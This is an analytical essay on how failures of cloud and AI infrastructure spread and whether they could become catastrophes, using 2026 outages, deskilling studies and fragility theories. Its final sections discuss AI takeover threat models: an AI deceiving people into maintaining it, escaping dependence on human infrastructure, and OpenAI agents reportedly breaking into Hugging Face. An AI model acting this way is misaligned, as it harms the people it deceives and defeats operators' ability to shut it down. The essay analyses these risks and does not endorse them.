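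The total hours lost vary just as much from year to year. Users lost 841 million hours in 2020 and 5,106 million in 2021, according to the ENISA figures in Simoco's *An insight from the ENISA Telecom Security Incident report* (2024). The total fell from 3,906 million in 2023 to 1,743 million in 2024. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that this fall may reflect sturdier networks and better management. They could be right, but a single year's improvement is weak evidence when the totals vary this much.

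Short records are especially misleading when rare events do much of the damage. Suppose a cloud has ten small software faults a year, each causing 1 unit of damage, and on average one attack every 50 years, causing 1,000 units. Long-run damage averages 30 units a year, of which attacks cause 20, or 67%. A ten-year record has an 82% chance of containing no attack (0.98^10), in which case damage would appear to average 10 units a year, all from software. If the record included one attack, the average would be 110 units a year, with 91% from attacks. More attacks would raise that share further, so no ten-year record could show a share close to 67%.

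A longer record would help, but the early part of a 500-year record would describe equipment that no longer existed. Estimates of rare losses therefore also have to draw on other evidence, such as engineering tests, near misses and the history of wars and floods.

### What the loss estimates count

Estimates of losses from the November 2026 Microsoft outage differ by a factor of at least 14. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS put insured losses at $300–500 million, Financial Express reports. The Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, put losses at about $7 billion, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

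These figures may both be right because they measure different things. Insured losses are what insurers expect to pay. They leave out the losses of companies without the right cover, and policies often exclude the first hours of an outage and cap the payment. The larger figure is meant to include uninsured losses. If both are accurate, insurers will pay for about 4–7% of the damage and customers will bear nearly all the rest.

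Spread across Microsoft 365's roughly 430 million users, $7 billion comes to about $16 each. This seems plausible for a day without email in a rich country. But it could be too high if people did the delayed work a day later, and International Business Times gives no breakdown to check this. Neither estimate is a good measure of harm to patients. Some NHS hospitals in Britain cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals.

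Surveys of companies can give much larger figures. Cisco's Splunk division found that the world's 2,000 largest companies each lose an average of $300 million a year to unplanned outages, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026). That totals $600 billion a year, about 85 times the estimated loss from Microsoft's outage. Either ordinary outages cost far more in total than the famous ones, or the two estimates count losses in very different ways. Splunk sells monitoring software, so it benefits if customers believe that outages are expensive.

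### Whether the failures of November 2026 had a common cause

The Microsoft 365 outage was one of eight failures that a column in The New Indian Express lists between 12 and 22 November. The others were at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the payroll company Workday, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, the US National Security Agency, Apple and Delta Air Lines. The FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November, which led to thousands of cancellations and more than 10,000 delays. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) calls it the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years.

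Eight failures in 11 days could be a coincidence, because random events often cluster. Suppose 100 organisations are so prominent that any serious failure makes national news, and each has one such failure a year at a random time. An 11-day period would contain three failures on average, and eight or more about 1.2% of the time. A year has about 33 such periods, so about one year in three would have a cluster this large (1 − 0.988^33). With only 50 such organisations, fewer than one year in 100 would have one.

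Nobody has a reliable count of such organisations or their failures, so timing alone can't settle the question. After the Microsoft outage, reporters may have covered failures they would have ignored in a quieter month. The length of the list also depends on how one counts knock-on effects. JPMorgan Chase's fault delayed payments at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank, so counting each bank separately would record one failure as four.

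The known causes are better evidence of whether the outages were linked, and they differ. According to CityNews, the FAA's systems became overloaded after a routine router replacement, and Chase had a hardware bug in a data centre. Workday's trouble followed a backup test that went wrong. A shared trigger would probably have left some common trace, such as the same faulty update at several organisations. The causes of some other failures are less clear, so two of those could still be linked.

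The New Indian Express column suggests that escaped AI agents might be responsible for these outages, but offers no evidence that agents were involved in any of them. International Business Times reports that Microsoft, Chase, United and the US Department of Homeland Security each ruled out a cyberattack or said there was no sign of one.

Other clusters do have a common cause. TechnologyChecker's *Internet Outage Tracker Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Cloudflare recorded 49 internet disruptions worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, up from 22 in the second. Eighteen of the 49 were shutdowns in Iraq during exams, and the exam calendar determined their timing.

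CityNews concludes that the November failures were separate but shared some underlying conditions, including reliance on a few providers, hidden bugs and routine maintenance that went wrong. Such conditions can make many unrelated failures more likely without triggering them together. The rush to install security patches could have had this effect. But maintenance also causes outages in ordinary months. In Uptime's 2026 survey, 41% of respondents who had suffered major network outages named configuration or change management among the most common causes. Showing that conditions were worse in November would require comparing the number of outages that followed maintenance that month with the usual number.

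## Whether an infrastructure failure could become a catastrophe

Microsoft's outage in November 2026 disrupted hospitals in Britain and Canada, but doctors went on treating emergencies and email returned within about a day. For an infrastructure failure to kill many people, or to leave a society unable to function for years, much more would probably have to go wrong:

1. Essential services come to rely on AI.
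2. The people and equipment that could do the work without it disappear.
3. A failure stops many of these services at once.
4. The failure outlasts their reserves and improvised substitutes.
5. Repairs need the systems that have failed.

If each of the five steps had a 30% chance of following from the ones before, the whole chain would have a 0.24% chance of happening (0.3⁵). At 60% each, the chance would be 7.8%, 32 times as high. Nobody has measured the real figures, but growing reliance on AI could raise several of them together, so a chain that is very unlikely today may not remain so.

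### What hospitals lost in November 2026

England's National Health Service went back to "other IT systems or paper records", according to Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*. The GMB union said that emergency call handlers couldn't pass on patients' details in the normal way, which created a large backlog, but that life-threatening call-outs seemed unaffected. Pharmacists had trouble reaching doctors' offices, which delayed prescriptions. British hospitals reportedly cancelled some caesarean appointments because their scheduling calendars had failed, though Zougla's *Ψηφιακό ντόμινο από το μπλακ άουτ της Microsoft* reports this third-hand, from a BBC journalist via the Daily Mail.

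The hospital network Unity Health Toronto declared a "Code Grey", its alert for infrastructure failure, but said patient care was unaffected, according to AM800 CKLW's *Microsoft outage impacting hospitals, universities and Via Rail services*. A Montreal hospital warned of delays. In Germany, federal agencies, the national railway, Lufthansa and Frankfurt airport initially reported no serious problems, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Microsoft-Panne* (2026).

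Hospitals coped by postponing planned work and protecting urgent work, which works only while they can handle all the urgent cases by hand. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients a day, 40 of them urgent, and can treat 70 a day using paper records. During an outage, it treats every urgent patient and 30 others, and the remaining 30 wait. If its capacity using paper records has shrunk to 30, the same outage leaves ten urgent patients untreated on the first day, and deaths become likely.

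The November outage shows how much hospitals rely on shared email and calendars, not on AI. AI may matter more in cancer screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44% and helped find more cancers. If a screening programme cut its staff to match, it could handle only 56% of its old workload when the AI failed. Routine screening can usually wait a few weeks, but the same cut in an emergency department would be far more dangerous.

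### How quickly people lose the ability to work without AI

Staff who remain may also lose skills they no longer practise. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly.

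A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors did better with AI but showed no significant lasting change.

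The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Each doctor also used the AI for only 69 to 312 procedures, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of relying on the AI for a decade, or about doctors who trained with it from the start.

In laboratory studies, people who had used AI help did worse without it later in the same session. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked through 12 problems with AI help and then continued without it. They solved fewer of the later problems than people who had no help at any point, and skipped more. In the first experiment, more people dropped out of the unassisted group, which may have exaggerated the gap. The researchers designed a second experiment to address this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill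 Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But participants chose whether to ask, so slower learners may have asked more often.

Aviation has a long history of automation. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but many struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position and decide what to do next. If the same is true outside aviation, an organisation that tests only whether staff can carry out a manual procedure may not notice that their judgement has declined.

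None of these studies shows that a profession has forgotten how to do its job. The loss of skill also seems partly avoidable. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that it depends on how people use AI, and that software can encourage them to keep doing the thinking that builds skill.

### Harmless inventions that add up

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) is that some future invention might, by default, destroy the civilisation that made it. *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) argues that useful, individually harmless inventions could have the same result as they accumulate. It proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

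His main example is farming. An efficient farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and the family could often borrow what it lacked from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, computer chips and software on distant servers. Without that software, a dairy farmer may not know how much feed the farm has. People used to keep such records on paper, but farmers discard old equipment, and techniques are lost when older workers leave.

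If a system needs all of its N parts, and each fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

If each part has a 1% failure rate and the system needs every part to work, a system of three parts fails about 3% of the time and one of 30 parts about 26%. If each of the 30 parts has an equally reliable, independent backup, the system fails only 0.3% of the time. The number of parts therefore matters much less than whether each one has a backup. Manheim acknowledges that computer networks are complex without being fragile, because engineers designed them to tolerate faults, but argues that such designs cope only with the faults their designers expected. Carlson and Doyle make a similar argument.

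For fragility to end in collapse, Manheim thinks that three conditions must hold:

- Nobody can replace the complex systems with simpler ones.
- Failures are rare enough for systems to grow far beyond anyone's ability to maintain or replace them before one occurs.
- Failures spread from system to system, or many systems depend on one point of failure.

Making failures rarer through a moderate investment in reliability could make an eventual disaster worse, because people stop preparing for failures they never see. AI infrastructure failures aren't yet that rare. The large clouds had 18 major outages in 2026 by 10 November, which gave customers plenty of reasons to keep a fallback.

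Manheim also expects companies to spend too little on reliability. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to prevent the further damage its failure would do to others.

His hypothesis would be refuted if, for example, engineers became able to foresee most failures. AI may be helping with this, since it has made software flaws much easier to find. But a program that finds a bug in one company's code won't necessarily detect a harmful interaction between a utility's circuit breakers and a data centre's batteries.

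### When nobody nearby can help

*Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) focuses more on crises that strike many places together. It describes three long-term trends: human activity is growing relative to the natural systems it depends on, connections between societies are becoming denser and faster, and technologies and institutions are becoming more alike. Stress can build up slowly in a society until it exceeds the society's capacity to cope and causes a sudden breakdown. Several breakdowns can combine and spread around the world. The paper illustrates this with two cases chosen from the financial, energy and food crises of 2008–2009, so it can't show how often crises follow this pattern.

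Homer-Dixon and colleagues point out that after most past crises, unaffected societies could supply money, materials and knowledge for repair. They argue that in a tightly connected world, fewer places will escape a major crisis, so less outside help will be available. They also recognise that connections can carry help. After the drone strikes, for example, AWS customers moved their workloads from the Gulf to other regions.

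People can also fall back on a different technology. Microsoft's outage affected more than 70 countries, so moving to another region would not have restored email. But telephones and paper still worked because they didn't depend on the failed gateway. An organisation that moves its telephone calls to the same cloud as its email loses some of this protection.

Average downtime doesn't reveal the danger of services failing together. Suppose ten hospitals are each out of action on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, a neighbour can nearly always take the patients. If all ten fail together, there is nowhere to send them on three or four days a year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that interactions between failures can also change the size of the losses, so a planner can't estimate the total by adding up figures from studies of each service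 alone.

### Repairs that need the broken system

An outage lasts longer when the people repairing a service depend on it, a problem one could call *restart dependence*. Suppose a telephone network needs electricity from the grid, and grid operators need telephones to coordinate the restart of power stations. This causes no trouble while both systems are running, but if both stop, neither can restart until somebody supplies a substitute, such as batteries for the telephone network. Grid operators prepare for this by keeping some "black start" power stations, which can start without outside electricity.

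Outages at communications companies have repeatedly disabled the tools engineers needed to fix them. In October 2021, a maintenance error disconnected Facebook's data centres and disabled the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages. Engineers had to go to the data centres in person, and the outage lasted about six hours. In July 2022, the Canadian network Rogers failed for more than a day. Its engineers lost remote access to their equipment because that access ran through the failed network, and many couldn't phone one another because their mobile phones used Rogers too. Some customers couldn't reach the emergency services.

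During Microsoft's outage in November 2026, engineers could still coordinate repairs through Teams chats, even though the outage disrupted Teams. Their diagnostic data was scattered across several internal systems, and Microsoft now plans to use AI agents to analyse such data faster, according to Head Topics' *Microsoft declares Code Red after historic 24-hour outage disrupted global services*. The agents could shorten an outage if they run on separate infrastructure. If they run on the systems they are supposed to help repair, engineers will depend on another repair tool that the same outage could disable.

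Logins are another common weak point. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026) reports that Worcestershire County Council's social care portals became hard to use because people couldn't receive the emails they needed to log in. The council asked people to telephone with urgent concerns about children and vulnerable adults. A company's own engineers could be locked out in the same way, so they need a login method that doesn't depend on the system they are trying to fix.

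### What past outages can and can't rule out

Past outages give good reasons to doubt that an infrastructure failure would become a catastrophe. None of the 62 major cloud outages that Control Plane has listed since 2020 seems to have caused mass deaths, and most ended within days. When Amazon couldn't restore its Gulf cloud regions for months, most customers moved elsewhere. ChatGPT and Claude have both been down for hours at a time, apparently without interrupting emergency care, which suggests that few vital services depend on either from hour to hour.

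The record of 62 major outages without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each outage had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in 62 would be only about 4%. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of seeing none would be 54%, so the record can't rule out a risk of that size. At 2026's rate of outages, a 1% risk would mean a catastrophe roughly every five years.

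A better reason for optimism is that people could see why the harm stayed limited. Staff had telephones, paper forms and enough knowledge to use them. But this is reassuring only as long as they keep all three. If hospitals come to depend on AI for decisions that doctors now make themselves, past outages will be a poor guide to future ones.

Hospitals and other organisations can test whether they are losing the ability to work without AI. A hospital could switch off its AI tools for a day, with extra staff standing by, and compare the number of patients it can treat with the number who urgently need treatment. If the margin between the two shrinks from year to year, the hospital is losing its fallback, even if it has had no serious outage. Without such tests, its backup plans may not work when they are needed. In Global News' *Microsoft declares ‘Code Red’ following 24-hour outage*, technology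 analyst Ritesh Kotak said of Microsoft that nobody can call a backup plan foolproof before testing it.

### Why permanent ruin is a separate claim

A disaster could kill millions of people without permanently ruining humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. They argue that anyone who predicts one of these must explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. It isn't enough to show that a failure could spread widely, or that a society hasn't recovered within some limited period, because it might recover later.

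Manheim offers part of such an explanation. Societies may be unable to return to older technology because they have scrapped the production lines and lost the people who knew how to use them. This is a good argument that a collapse could last a long time, but a less convincing one that it would be permanent. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, people live in many places and in very different circumstances, and recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or machines. A farm that lost its software would probably have some terrible harvests, but its owners could learn to keep paper records again.

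An outage in AI infrastructure therefore seems unlikely to cause permanent ruin on its own. It could still make a war or a pandemic much worse by disabling hospitals or communications when people most needed them.

### Whether fragility also limits AI systems

Some researchers argue that AI systems' dependence on fragile infrastructure limits how dangerous they could become. In 2023, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* that AI depends on people for its materials, energy and maintenance, so an AI system that wiped out humanity would lose the workers who kept it running.

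Recent outages suggest that a data centre can need human intervention within hours. Staff had to reset chillers by hand after the storm in Washington state and switch the power supply manually in London. An unattended data centre would probably lose its power or cooling long before it ran out of working chips. During Meta's Llama 3 training job, faults in GPUs and their memory occurred at a rate of about 9% of the chips per year. If each fault disabled a chip for good and nobody replaced any, about 62% would still work after five years (0.91⁵).

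Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction, disagrees that an AI's dependence on human infrastructure would protect people. He argued in 2022 that a sufficiently intelligent system could build up its own capabilities until it no longer needed that infrastructure, perhaps by persuading people to assemble molecular machines it had designed. This would end the dependence, but it assumes abilities that no AI system has demonstrated. Sienicki and Sienicki treat access to the outside world and the ability to keep operating as conditions separate from capability, so showing that a system is highly intelligent wouldn't show that it meets either condition.

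A more modest reply is that, even without such abilities, AI systems may need human labour but not humanity's consent, because people will maintain a data centre for wages, or because somebody has deceived them about what it is doing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on machines that people were maintaining as usual. Fragile supply chains may therefore prevent an AI system from surviving without people, but they do much less to limit the harm it could do while people keep it running. If robots learned to do the maintenance, AI systems would also depend less on people to survive.

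Human reliance on AI also makes it harder to use this fragility as a safeguard. Operators can stop a dangerous system by cutting its power, but they may hesitate if hospitals depend on the same system. The decision is much easier if those hospitals can work without AI for a week.
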